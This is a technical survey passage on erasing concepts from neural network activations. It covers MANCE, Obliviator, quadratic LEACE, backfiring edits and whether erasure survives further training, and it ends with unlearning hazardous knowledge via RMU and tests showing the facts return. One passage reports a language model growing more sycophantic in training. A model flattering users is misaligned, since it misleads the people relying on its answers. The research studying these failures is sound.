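1. Train a neural network to predict the concept from the current activations. To save time, MANCE does this only every eighth round and otherwise reuses the last network.
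2. For each activation, compute the gradient of the network's output, which is the direction in which a small change affects the prediction most.
3. Find the activation's nearest neighbours among the original, unedited activations, and compute the main directions in which these neighbours vary.
4. Keep only the part of the gradient that lies along those directions, with more weight on directions in which the neighbours vary more.
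5. Shift the activation along the result, against its current component in that direction, by at most a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours.

For example, suppose the gradient is (0.48, 0.64, 0.6), and the neighbours have a spread of 3 along the first axis, 1 along the second and none along the third. MANCE drops the third component, since natural activations don't vary along that axis. It multiplies the other two by 3 and 1, then rescales the result to length 1, giving about (0.91, 0.41, 0). If the neighbours are 2 units away on average, the activation moves by at most 0.2 along this line.

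The probe-guided rounds reduced leakage the most. MANCE without any preparation left 2.0 points of leakage, compared with 8.9 for LEACE and the covariance step without MANCE. Equalising the means first helped a little, and the covariance step removed the last point of leakage but reduced coverage by two settings.

Avitan and colleagues attribute the low damage to the restriction in steps 3 and 4. Their evidence is a version that follows the full gradient, which left 9.8 points of leakage and which they tested in only 30 settings. But this version also dropped the limit on distance in step 5. MANCE adjusts the step multiplier for each activation to keep the movement short, while this version used MANCE's average multiplier for every activation. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of direction from that of distance.

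MANCE is also less convenient than LEACE. In one test, it took about eight minutes to fit, compared with four seconds for LEACE. Editing a new activation also requires a search through the original activations, so anyone who uses MANCE to protect sensitive data has to keep an unprotected copy.

### Measuring dependence directly: Obliviator

Obliviator minimises the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence. HSIC sums the squared covariances between functions of the vector and functions of the label, over a full set of pairs of such functions. A kernel defines each of the two function classes. With characteristic kernels, HSIC is zero only when the vector and the label are independent.

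HSIC is closely related to maximum mean discrepancy. If two labels are equally common and we code them as (1, 0) and (0, 1), with the ordinary inner product as the label kernel, HSIC is exactly one eighth of the squared maximum mean discrepancy between the two labelled groups.

Obliviator alternates between two steps:

1. Train a neural network, the encoder, to turn the current vectors into new ones. The new vectors should have low HSIC with the concept and high HSIC with the original vectors and the previous round's vectors. If task labels are available, the encoder also tries to keep HSIC with those high.
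2. Consider functions of the new vectors that have no covariance with the concept, and select those most strongly related to the information worth keeping. Their values become the input to the next round.

The second step makes useful information more prominent, so the next encoder is less likely to discard it. It can also change the number of coordinates. If it does, the result can be used to train a separate classifier, but it doesn't fit back into the language model.

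In Akbari and colleagues' tests on BERT, the best earlier methods left probe accuracy 8 to 14 points above chance, whereas Obliviator brought it close to chance. Simai and colleagues found that when Obliviator reduced gender accuracy on BERT's biography vectors to about 56%, profession accuracy fell from about 80% to about 56%, or to 61% if the method had used profession labels. This loss may explain why, in the MANCE experiment, Obliviator didn't reduce gender accuracy to chance for any model at the 5-point budget.

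How much erasure harms other predictions also depends on the sample. Akbari and colleagues fitted Obliviator on samples of tweets that differed in how strongly dialect was related to sentiment. Erasing dialect harmed sentiment prediction more when the relation was stronger.

### Density matching with a projection

The projection that Saillenfest and Lemberger fit by minimising maximum mean discrepancy is a simpler edit than Obliviator's. In the parity example, a projection that drops any one coordinate would be enough, because the other two have the same distribution in both groups.

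The main choice is how many dimensions to keep. They tested several values on BERT's biography vectors, where always guessing the larger group identifies gender 53.5% of the time. Nonlinear classifiers gave these results:

| Dimensions kept | Means equalised first | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 (no edit) | – | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 150 | yes | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 | yes | 54.1% | 54.1% |
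| 10 | no | 58.8% | 53.4% |

Equalising the means first let the method keep 50 dimensions and still leak less than it had with 10 dimensions and unequalised means. Saillenfest and Lemberger conclude that minimising the discrepancy alone has difficulty removing strong linear signals. Low-order matching can therefore be useful preparation for a stronger method even when it isn't enough by itself.

A projection can hide a nonlinear pattern only by discarding dimensions that contribute to it, and those dimensions may contain other useful information. On tweets, the method had to reduce the vectors to 15 dimensions, and a probe still identified the dialect 57.2% of the time, compared with 53.7% for two earlier nonlinear methods.

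### The conditional autoencoder

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses a vector into a code, and the decoder reconstructs the vector from the code. Simai and colleagues also give the decoder the concept label, so the code doesn't need to contain it. They train both networks to minimise

reconstruction error + λ · HSIC(code, concept)

where λ sets the strength of erasure. The first term discourages the encoder from discarding anything except the label, and the second penalises it for leaving information about the label in the code. After training, the code is the erased vector.

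This could work perfectly for the parity triples. If the code is the first two coordinates, it is independent of the label. The label is the product of all three coordinates, so the decoder can recover the third by multiplying the first two by the label.

On the biographies, Simai and colleagues measured leakage with neural networks that had five hidden layers. They trained each probe from three starting points and counted the most accurate. The baseline for gender is 53.7%. These are approximate results at one erasure strength for each model:

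| Model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Obliviator's profession accuracy at similar gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The autoencoder kept much more information about profession, even though it didn't use profession labels. It did not fully hide gender, especially on LLaMA, where the probe's accuracy was still about 9 points above the baseline. On BERT, a strong setting of λ lowered gender accuracy to 54.7%, with profession accuracy at 72.3%.

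The theory behind the method assumes that everything worth preserving is independent of the concept, but profession and gender are clearly not independent. In a simulation, Simai and colleagues made one of three hidden variables increasingly dependent on the concept. The probe stayed near chance throughout, but the autoencoder gradually lost information about that variable while preserving the other two.

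### What perfect erasure must cost

Some loss is unavoidable even for an ideal method. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, derive a limit for cases with finitely many possible vectors, each of which determines the concept. If X is the original vector, A the concept and Z a perfectly erased vector, then

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

The left side is the information that Z retains about X. The right side is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows the concept. With two equally common groups, this uncertainty is one bit less than the total information in X. The parity triples contain three bits, so the limit is two. The code in the autoencoder example keeps two bits and therefore reaches it.

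A deterministic edit, which always sends the same vector to the same place, reaches the limit only if the two groups' distributions have the same list of probabilities, so that each vector in one group can be sent to the same place as an equally likely vector in the other. For example, suppose one group contains vectors a and b, with probability 50% each, and the other contains c with probability 90% and d with probability 10%. The only deterministic edit that hides the group completely sends all four vectors to the same point, which erases all the information in them.

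Random edits can do better. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use them when the distributions differ, but hold that the limit is then out of reach. This example is a counterexample:

- a goes to point 1
- b goes to point 2 four times in five, and otherwise to point 3
- c goes to point 1 five times in nine, and otherwise to point 2
- d goes to point 3

The three points have probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10% in both groups, so seeing a point gives no information about the group. Anyone who knows both the point and the group can work out the original vector, so the edit reaches the limit of about 0.73 bits.

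One bit is a tiny fraction of the information in an activation, but losing it can greatly reduce accuracy on a related task. In the earlier example, 80% of women were nurses and 80% of men were surgeons. Any prediction of profession that is independent of gender must be wrong for at least 30% of people, however much other information the vectors retain.

Akbari and colleagues found that Obliviator damaged profession prediction less on vectors from LLaMA and DeepSeek than on those from BERT. They suggest the damage reflects how each model represents gender and profession, not necessarily a link between the two in the world. The model's representation can only be part of the explanation, because a link between gender and profession in the data limits every model's vectors in the same way.

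### When a probe finds nothing

Some erasers train an encoder against an adversarial classifier, as DANN does in domain adaptation. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), Elazar and Goldberg warned that a new classifier trained afterwards may still recover the concept even when the adversary can't. The information may remain in a form that the adversary hasn't learned to use.

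Avitan and colleagues follow this advice by training new probes for the test. But these probes are weaker than the ones MANCE trains for its own use. The test probes have 128 hidden units and train for 200 steps, compared with 512 units and 800 steps for MANCE's. In many settings, the test probe's accuracy equalled the share of the most common label to three decimal places. A probe that always predicts the most common label would get this accuracy, and it could do so either because the information is gone or because the probe failed to learn.

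The probe missed gender information in at least one case. On Gemma-3-12B, it found no gender leakage after LEACE, but 6.7 points after LEACE followed by the covariance step. The covariance step only deletes directions, so any information that remained after it was also there before.

Avitan and colleagues also chose the best round using the same test examples they used to measure leakage, which favours low figures for methods that work in rounds. MANCE had 60 rounds to choose from, while LEACE had a single result. This probably can't explain a drop from 8.9 points to zero, but it is a reason to doubt that the leakage is exactly zero.

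Simai and colleagues used stronger probes, but these were not always the most sensitive. After they erased race (inferred from dialect) from one set of tweets, a network with four hidden layers recovered it 52.9% of the time, against a baseline of 50.1%. A much simpler method, which labels each tweet by its nearest neighbours, was right 57.3% of the time.

A probe that receives only the edited vector can also miss leakage within task groups, as with the chest X-rays. For the biographies, one probe could predict gender no better than chance overall while another still predicted it among surgeons, for example. All the leakage figures in this section come from probes that did not receive the profession.

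A statistical test can check for independence directly, without a probe. Simai and colleagues computed the HSIC, a measure of dependence, between the erased vectors and race, then shuffled the race labels 500 times to see how large it would be by chance. They repeated this on 20 separate samples for each of two tweet datasets. At their significance level of 5%, about one false alarm in 20 is normal. For unedited BERT vectors, the test detected dependence in every sample of 1,000 tweets.

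| Tweets per sample | Dependence detected after erasure, mention dataset | Dependence detected after erasure, sentiment dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The autoencoder made race much harder to detect but did not remove it completely, and samples of 1,000 tweets were too small to show that some information about race remained.

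## Training new networks on images whose class means and covariances were equalised

The probes so far were mostly small classifiers trained on activations. Quirke and Belrose instead trained new, full-sized image classifiers on photographs edited so that every class had the same mean and covariance. The concept being erased is the class label the network is supposed to learn, so complete erasure would make learning impossible. Equalising means and covariances does not erase the label completely, but there was good reason to expect it to slow learning, because networks seem to rely on these statistics first.

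### Networks learn low-order statistics first

In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022), Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt fitted a Gaussian to each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs of things such as dogs and ships. The fake images they drew from these Gaussians had the right mean and covariance for their class but no other structure. They trained one network on the real photographs and an identical one on the fakes. For about the first 50 training steps, both were equally good at classifying real photographs. When the fakes came from a generative network that also captured some higher-order statistics, the two networks performed equally well for about 1,000 steps.

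They could explain this for a single artificial neuron, whose weights first line up with the difference between the class means, then adjust for the covariances, and only later respond to fourth-order statistics.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed this design in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*. They trained networks on real images, saved copies during training, and tested each copy on synthetic images.

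In one test, the synthetic images shared only the means and covariances of the real classes. To a person, the CIFAR-10 versions look nothing like aeroplanes or cats, yet networks early in training classified many of them correctly. Accuracy later fell, often below the 10% expected from guessing. On images that matched only first-order statistics, accuracy peaked earlier and at a lower level.

The other test used the least-movement affine map from the profession experiments to give images of one class the mean and covariance of another. After about 1,000 training steps, ConvNeXt V2, a modern convolutional network, assigned over 40% of these images to the class whose statistics they had received. This effect also faded with further training.

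Belrose and colleagues offer a heuristic explanation based on expanding a network's average loss as a series in the moments of its inputs. The terms of order n contain a factor of 1/n!, so the high-order terms start out small and begin to matter only as training changes the network.

*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports the same sequence in networks that generate images, which began to use higher-order statistics after about 1,000 steps. The cause may be how frequent a pattern is, rather than the order of the moments. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, suggests that networks may learn the most frequent patterns first, and that in natural data low-order statistics happen to describe those patterns well.

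### Quadratic LEACE

Quirke and Belrose removed these statistics and measured how much learning suffered. Their main method, quadratic LEACE, gives all classes a common mean and covariance while moving the images as little as possible. It has two steps:

1. Find the common mean and covariance that are cheapest to reach. If we replace each class by a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance, the answer is the Gaussian with the lowest average transport cost from all of them.
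2. Move each class to this target with its own affine map. This is the map for two groups again, except that every class now moves to a shared target.

The common mean is the average of the class means, weighted by class size. The common covariance S is harder to find. It satisfies

S = Σᵢ λᵢ (S^½ Σᵢ S^½)^½

where the sum runs over the classes, λᵢ is the share of images in class i and Σᵢ inside the brackets is that class's covariance. Quirke and Belrose solve this with an iterative algorithm.

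With one coordinate, the common standard deviation is the weighted average of the class standard deviations. For example, two classes of equal size with standard deviations of 1 and 2 both end up with 1.5, so distances from the class mean grow by half in the first class and shrink by a quarter in the second.

This is the smallest edit that equalises the class means and covariances, whatever the shape of the classes. If the classes are Gaussian, the edit makes their distributions identical. Otherwise, their higher moments may still differ, so the edit stops quadratic probes from predicting the label but may not stop other probes.

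### Two approximate versions

Quadratic LEACE requires an image's class label to edit the image. Quirke and Belrose also tried a label-free approximation, which applies the same map to every image. It first equalises the means with ordinary LEACE. It then finds the direction in which some class's covariance differs most from the average over classes, and deletes that direction from all images. It recomputes the covariances and repeats this step. In one example, it deleted only 15 directions from images with 12,288 coordinates. The covariance step that Avitan and colleagues applied to language models is similar but deletes only two directions.

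A gradient-based version edits the pixels of the original photographs directly. It reduces the sum of the differences between class means, the differences between class covariances, and the distance from the originals. It keeps every pixel within the valid brightness range, and people can still easily recognise the edited images. However, it doesn't produce a map that one could apply to new images.

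### Description length as a measure of difficulty

To measure how hard the edited images were to learn from, Quirke and Belrose used prequential description length, following Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. Suppose two people have the same images, but only one of them has the labels and wants to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. The sender goes through the labels in blocks:

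1. Send the first block without any model. With ten classes, this costs log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, per label.
2. Both people train the same network on the labels sent so far.
3. Send the next block, using the network's predictions to shorten the message. A label to which the network gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a label with a probability of one half costs one bit.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the receiver has every label.

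The total, called the description length, is equivalent to the area under the learning curve, which plots the loss on new images against the number of training images. A network that learns from few images has a shorter description length than one that reaches the same loss only after training on many more.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The table shows description lengths on CIFAR-10 after Quirke and Belrose normalised every pixel and colour channel to mean 0 and variance 1. Higher numbers mean slower learning. The plain network is fully connected, LeNet is a small convolutional network from 1998, and Swin V2 is an image transformer.

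| Network | Unedited | LEACE | Label-free approximation | Gradient-based | Quadratic LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

The plain network's results are what we would expect from the learning order. Equalising the means increased the description length by 19%, and equalising the covariances as well increased it by 60%. The figure of 11.41 was the same in every run to two decimal places, so the network may never have done better than guessing.

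ConvNeXt V2 gave the opposite result, which Quirke and Belrose call backfiring. Quadratic LEACE cut its description length by two thirds, so the images became much easier to classify after an edit meant to remove class information.

On CIFAR-10, the effect appeared late. In the first epochs (passes through the training images), quadratic LEACE slowed ConvNeXt and Swin more than any other edit did. After about 16 epochs the loss suddenly dropped, and both networks ended with a lower loss than on unedited images. Quirke and Belrose attribute Swin's higher description length to its long early period of high loss. (This treats the learning curve as running over training time. In terms of dataset size, it would mean that Swin needed many images before it improved.)

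Backfiring also occurred in plain networks with two or three layers trained on CIFARNet, a larger set of photographs at higher resolution, so it isn't limited to modern architectures.

The label-free approximation had surprisingly little effect. For ConvNeXt and Swin it gave a shorter description length than LEACE alone, even though it applies LEACE and then deletes more. Quirke and Belrose suspected that deleting high-variance directions partly normalises the data, which helps training, but their test was inconclusive. The paper's conclusion states that all the quadratic methods backfired, but according to its results section, the gradient-based version did not backfire and the label-free version can't, as a small example shows.

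The conclusion also calls LEACE a reliable way to make features harder to learn, but on these normalised images it raised ConvNeXt's description length by only 0.11, about as much as the results varied between runs.

### How class-specific maps add label information

Suppose an image has only two pixels, each either dark (−1) or bright (1). In class A the two pixels match 80% of the time, and in class B they match 20% of the time. Dark and bright are equally common in both classes, so the class means are equal, but the correlation between the pixels is 0.6 in A and −0.6 in B. The best possible classifier checks whether the pixels match and is right 80% of the time.

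Class A has variance 1.6 along the diagonal where the pixels match and 0.4 along the other diagonal. In class B these values are swapped. The common covariance has variance 0.9 along both diagonals, because the average of √1.6 and √0.4 is √0.9. Matching it scales class A by 0.75 along the first diagonal and by 1.5 along the second, and does the reverse to class B.

| Original image | New position if in class A | New position if in class B |
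|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0.75, 0.75) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| (−1, −1) | (−0.75, −0.75) | (−1.5, −1.5) |
| (1, −1) | (1.5, −1.5) | (0.75, −0.75) |
| (−1, 1) | (−1.5, 1.5) | (−0.75, 0.75) |

The edit has turned the square into two parallelograms, each elongated along a different diagonal. Their means and covariances are equal, so no quadratic probe beats a constant guess under a convex loss. But the parallelograms share no corners, so a more flexible classifier can now identify the class every time, up from 80% of the time before the edit. The classes first differ in their fourth moments. For example, the average of x₁³x₂ is −0.76 in class A and 0.76 in class B.

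Quirke and Belrose give the same explanation for real photographs. Brightness is limited, so the images lie in a box with one dimension per coordinate, and each class's map slants this box differently. A sufficiently expressive network can learn to recognise the slant. This would also explain why the loss fell so late on CIFAR-10, since the traces these maps leave are in higher-order statistics, which networks learn last.

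A map that is the same for every image can't add information in this way, because it sends an image at (1, 1) to the same place whatever its class. If we delete one diagonal from both classes, as the label-free approximation might, the best classifier is still right 80% of the time.

The gradient-based version lacks this guarantee, because its adjustments depend on the labels. It did not backfire in these experiments, perhaps because it keeps each image close to the original and within the valid range.

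### Evidence from class-specific blurring

Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi (2023), in *CUDA*, used the same effect deliberately, to let people publish photographs that are useless for training a classifier. Their method blurs all images of a class with one randomly generated filter, using a different filter for each class. Apart from a rescaling of brightness, the blur is a linear map that depends on the class.

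They trained a convolutional network on blurred CIFAR-10 images and tested it in several ways:

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | unedited | 94.66% |
| One filter per class | unedited | 21.34% |
| One filter per class | blurred with their own class's filter | 99.91% |
| One filter per class | blurred with another class's filter | 2.53% |
| One filter for all classes | unedited | 90.47% |

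The network had learned to recognise the filters and made little use of what the photographs showed. When the filters were swapped, accuracy fell well below the 10% expected from guessing, presumably because the network predicted each filter's original class. The last row shows that blurring itself did little harm. *SoK* (2026), a survey of ways to make data unlearnable, lists class-specific blurring among the known shortcuts.

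These filters were random and did not equalise the class statistics. They can make the class covariances differ, so even a quadratic probe might detect them, whereas quadratic LEACE leaves only higher-order traces. Still, the experiment shows that a network can easily learn to recognise the map applied to an image instead of the image's content. Swapping the maps on test images would also be a good test for quadratic LEACE. If ConvNeXt relies on the traces, it should classify a dog image edited with another class's map as that other class.

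### Learning from phases alone

A 2026 study of image statistics helps separate the loss of low-order information from the addition of traces. We can write any image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (where its peaks lie). In textures and other images that look statistically the same everywhere, the amplitudes determine the covariance, and the phases affect only higher-order statistics.

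In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) first trained a small network to distinguish photographs of cotton from photographs of lace. Early in training, swapping the Fourier phases between the classes did not affect the network's performance, so it was relying on the amplitudes. Later in training, the swap worsened its performance.

They then asked how hard it is to learn from phases alone. In their theory, a single neuron has to separate two classes that have the same mean and covariance and differ only in fourth-order statistics. If all coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the neuron needs more than about N³ examples, where N is the number of coordinates. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so N³ is about 29 billion, while the dataset has 50,000 training images.

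Networks learn from real photographs much faster than this. Ricci and colleagues attribute the speed to natural images having most of their variance in a few slowly varying waves. They conjecture that the number of examples needed grows only slightly faster than N if the difference between the classes lies in one of these waves.

Their experiments support this account. They trained a convolutional network on ImageNet photographs sorted into ten broad classes. Setting every amplitude to 1 delayed learning considerably. Giving every image the dataset's average amplitudes also removed the amplitude differences between classes, but learning started sooner. Neither edit depends on an image's class, so neither can add label information.

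Networks can therefore learn classes from higher-order statistics without class-specific traces. Quadratic LEACE keeps a common covariance in which some directions are much stronger than others, so we should expect it to slow learning on natural images but not prevent it. Losing information can't explain ConvNeXt's description length of 1.67, though, because the task became easier than on unedited images.

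### Other edits that depend on the label

Several methods from earlier sections also treat the groups differently, including Singh and colleagues' edits and the version of *LEACE* for labelled vectors, which shifts each group to the common mean.

Even a shift like this can reveal the class. Suppose two classes are equally large and a particular pixel is exactly 0 in many images of both, but its average is 0.2 higher in one class. Moving both classes to the common mean turns these zeros into −0.1 in that class and 0.1 in the other. Anyone who notices the two values can identify the class of these images. In a real example, subtracting a prediction based on each patient's own attributes from the chest X-ray embeddings made the chest tube easier to detect.

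Using the label to choose the map is harmless if the final distributions are identical. Del Barrio and colleagues also give each group its own map, but if their repair is exact, no classifier can tell the groups apart. The problem arises when the maps equalise only some statistics.

Ordinary LEACE and the projection of Saillenfest and Lemberger avoid the problem by applying the same map to everyone. *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants* (2023) develops fairness repairs that don't require each person's group label, but they handle only one binary attribute.

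An edit can also use a predicted label, as when Singh and colleagues trained a network to decide which biographies to move. The prediction depends only on the vector, so the edited vector can't contain more information about gender than the original. The edit may still make the existing information easier for a probe to find.

### What this implies for language models

Language models also seem to learn low-order statistics first. Belrose and colleagues proved that the frequencies of single tokens, pairs and longer sequences correspond to moments of the vectors that represent a text. They generated text from the frequencies of single tokens or pairs alone, and tested copies of the Pythia models saved during training on it. The loss reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000, then fell again. The researchers attribute the second fall to in-context learning, in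 which a model adapts its predictions to the preceding text.

These moments describe the model's input text, so they don't measure how hard it would be to learn a concept from the model's activations after the group covariances were equalised. A trained model has already turned complicated patterns in the text into convenient features, so a small probe on its activations has a large advantage over a new network given only pixels.

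Whether an edit can backfire depends on how it chooses its map. A model in ordinary use has no true toxicity label for the text it is writing, so a steering rule must rely on the activations alone and can't add label information. Researchers can add label information when they edit a labelled set of activations and then train probes on it. Activations don't have fixed limits like pixels, but any other difference from a Gaussian shape could leave a similar trace. The gender-conversion experiment by Simai and colleagues may be an example, since matching both moments made the original gender easier to recover.

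Unlike ConvNeXt, which was trained on the equalised images, the later layers of a frozen model have not been trained on the edited vectors, so they could not have learned what the traces mean. This kind of backfiring therefore requires a new probe or further training of the model.

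## Whether removal lasts when the model is trained further

Developers often go on training a model after editing it, to adapt it to a new task or newer data, and anyone who downloads its weights can do the same. Whether a removed concept stays removed depends on where the edit sits in relation to the weights that training changes. There are three common arrangements:

- The edit stays in the network as a fixed step, and training changes only the layers after it.
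- The edit stays as a fixed step, but training also changes the layers before it.
- The developer merges the edit into the weights, and training can change those weights.

A tiny linear network shows the difference. Its two inputs, bird and background, are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and its target is bird + 2 × background. The earlier layer writes bird to coordinate 1 and 2 × background to coordinate 2, and the output layer adds the two coordinates. An edit then deletes coordinate 2, so the output depends only on bird.

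### Training only the later layers

The output layer now receives only the bird, and no choice of weights can bring back the background. More generally, if a fixed edit maps two activations to the same point, no later layer can distinguish them. Training can recover at most what the best possible probe could extract from the edited activations. For the two groups with equal means and variances of 1 and 4, that probe would be 66% accurate.

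Training can reach this limit even though the group means are equal. A layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The average of |x| is about 0.80 in the narrow group and 1.60 in the wide one, so the groups have different means again after this layer. A new network trained on edited images is an extreme case, since all of its layers come after the edit.

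In a language model, the edit also has to cover every token position, because attention moves information between positions and can copy the concept from any position left unedited.

### Training the earlier layers as well

The edit still deletes coordinate 2, but the earlier layer can learn to write the background to coordinate 1. Suppose it does so with weight a, which starts at zero. The output's error is then (a − 2) × background. If the loss is half the squared error, its slope with respect to a is a − 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, a reaches 0.2 after one step and 1.3 after ten. By then the background has regained 65% of its original influence on the output.

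Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, derived the general rule for two-layer linear networks. The new encoding grows along the direction the output layer already reads, at a rate proportional to the correlation between the network's error and the concept. If the concept doesn't help with the training task, that correlation is zero and the encoding doesn't start to grow.

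### Merging the edit into the weights

If a layer computes Wu + b and the edit replaces each activation x with Px + q, the developer can fold both into one layer with weights PW and bias Pb + q. This layer gives the same outputs as a separate edit, but further training can now change PW directly.

In the example, folding the edit into the weights sets the weight from the background to coordinate 2 to zero, but the output layer still uses coordinate 2. Training can therefore restore the background's influence through both coordinates at once, and the background regains 89% of its influence in ten steps instead of 65%. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, so every layer before the edit point can add the concept back.

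### Birds on misleading backgrounds

Fel and colleagues at Goodfire tested fixed edits on an image classifier that distinguishes landbirds from waterbirds. They made 2,066 training pictures in which every landbird appeared on land and every waterbird on water, so a classifier could score perfectly in training using only the background. The test set had 256 other birds, each shown on both backgrounds. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background.

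Fitting LEACE to the training pictures would have failed. The kind of bird always matches the background in those pictures, so equalising the means for the two backgrounds would also equalise the means for the two kinds of bird, and a linear classifier could then learn nothing. Fel and colleagues instead estimated the background's direction from 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds.

They first froze the encoder, a general-purpose network called DINOv2, and trained only a classifier on its final activations. Their own method leaves the activations alone and penalises the classifier if its output responds to the background direction. This method reached over 94% accuracy, and LEACE and projection, which deletes the background direction, did about as well.

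They then trained the encoder too, recomputing the background direction every 100 steps. Ordinary training reached 51.6%, and most versions of the penalty method applied at the last layer reached 93% to 97.7%. After projection or LEACE at the last layer, even a new nonlinear probe could not detect the background.

Editing the encoder's ninth block and training all the layers gave a different result. After LEACE, a new linear probe for the background had an AUROC of 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Two blocks later, a linear probe could detect the background again. The edit made the groups' means equal, but their covariances still pointed in different directions. A quadratic probe can detect that difference, and a ReLU layer can turn it back into a difference in means. Projection and LEACE also gave lower worst-group accuracy than the penalty method, which scored between 85.9%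 and 93.8%. The later blocks were probably using some of the remaining background information.

Fel and colleagues say the background moved into the covariance, but some of the covariance difference was probably there from the start. They did not also try matching the covariances. Doing so would have removed the difference they identified, but earlier layers that are still being trained could in principle encode the background in third or higher moments.

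A second experiment used chest X-rays and a frozen encoder. In the 1,152 training images, every patient with a collapsed lung had a chest tube and nobody else did. A linear classifier trained on these images had a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%, compared with 56.0% when the training data were balanced. The erasure methods closed most of this gap. Each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 points.

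### Accuracy just after a fresh erasure

Fel and colleagues also check whether a network still uses the concept. They fit a new erasure to the current activations, apply it, and measure accuracy before the network can adapt. If accuracy falls to the level achievable without the concept, the network was relying on a linear encoding of it. If accuracy stays above that level, the network is using the concept in a form the erasure does not remove.

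This check used a small artificial network, not the bird classifier. The network had seven inputs, one of them unwanted, and two nonlinear blocks, one before the edit and one after it. The best possible accuracy was 79.2%, or 60.8% without the unwanted input. After ordinary training, they deleted the direction that correlated with the unwanted input and trained all the weights for another 6,000 steps. They kept deleting the original direction in one version and found the direction again every 20 steps in the other. The table gives results from late in training. R² is the share of the unwanted input's variance that a probe can explain.

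| | Direction never updated | Direction updated every 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| R² of a linear probe | 1.00 | 0.12–0.27 |
| Accuracy just after a fresh erasure | 57–60% | 79% |

When the erasure kept its original direction, the network rebuilt a linear encoding elsewhere within 100 steps and returned to the best possible accuracy. A fresh erasure removed the new encoding. When the erasure was updated regularly, the network learned to store the unwanted input as something close to a product with the other inputs. A nonlinear probe could still recover it, with an R² of at least 0.95, and the network used it as effectively as before. *LEACE* left open whether training could get around an equal-means constraint by encoding a concept nonlinearly, and this result shows that it could in this small network.

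The nonlinear encoding was useful only because a nonlinear block came after the edit. When Fel and colleagues removed that block, accuracy fell to about 50%. Each rebuilt encoding had overlapped with the useful inputs, so each update also deleted part of those inputs.

It is unclear how often one has to update the direction to produce this effect. In a similar experiment with a single run, updates every 20 steps still led to a linear encoding, and only updates every 10 steps or fewer led to a nonlinear one. The check is also harder to interpret on real data. Fel and colleagues could calculate the best accuracy achievable without the unwanted input because they had designed the task, but a developer would usually have to estimate it.

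### Deleting a direction only during training

An edit can also be temporary. In concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, developers delete chosen concept directions from a model's activations during fine-tuning, then run the finished model without the deletion. They do this to keep the model from learning an unwanted behaviour from its training data.

The linear network shows why this could work. While the deletion is in place, training doesn't change how the earlier layer writes to the deleted direction or how the output layer reads from it, so both layers use that direction as they did before fine-tuning once the developer lifts the deletion. But if the concept helps with the training task, the model can still learn to use it through another direction, as happened with the background in coordinate 1.

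Fel and colleagues tried a related technique on OLMo 3 7B, a language model that becomes more sycophantic during one stage of its training. During training, they steered the model's activations along a sycophancy direction, computed as a difference of means. This limited the rise in sycophancy with moderate success. Filtering the training data worked less well, and its results resembled those of training at a lower learning rate. There was little to filter out, since an LLM judge had found sycophancy in under 1% of the data.

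### Representation misdirection and relearning

Several experiments on further training concern the removal of knowledge, such as facts that could help someone make a biological weapon. A common method is representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. It fine-tunes the model to minimise

‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x′) − h₀(x′)‖²

where x is text about the unwanted subject and x′ is other text. The activation at a chosen layer is h, and h₀ is its value in the original model. The vector u is a random direction that stays fixed, c sets how far along it the activations should go, and α sets how strongly to protect other text.

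RMU pushes every activation for the unwanted subject towards the same point and leaves the activations for other text where they were. If it worked perfectly, the two groups would have different means, and a linear probe could easily tell which text was about the unwanted subject. RMU is therefore not moment matching, and experiments with it are only indirect evidence about matched means and covariances. They are relevant because RMU, like moment matching, changes activations through an edit that later training can undo.

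Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test of whether knowledge has been removed from a model or only hidden. They tried to remove a set of facts unrelated to one another, fine-tuned the model on four fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. If the remaining facts return, they must have been in the weights all along, because training on the other facts could not have taught them. Testing the model on the same facts used for fine-tuning would show little, since the fine-tuning could teach them again.

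They used RMU and two other methods to try to remove facts, such as the years of historical events, from Llama 3 8B. After fine-tuning on 628 questions, the models regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same fine-tuning. This ratio somewhat overstates the recovery, since guessing among four answers already gives 25% accuracy, but the methods still can't have removed much.

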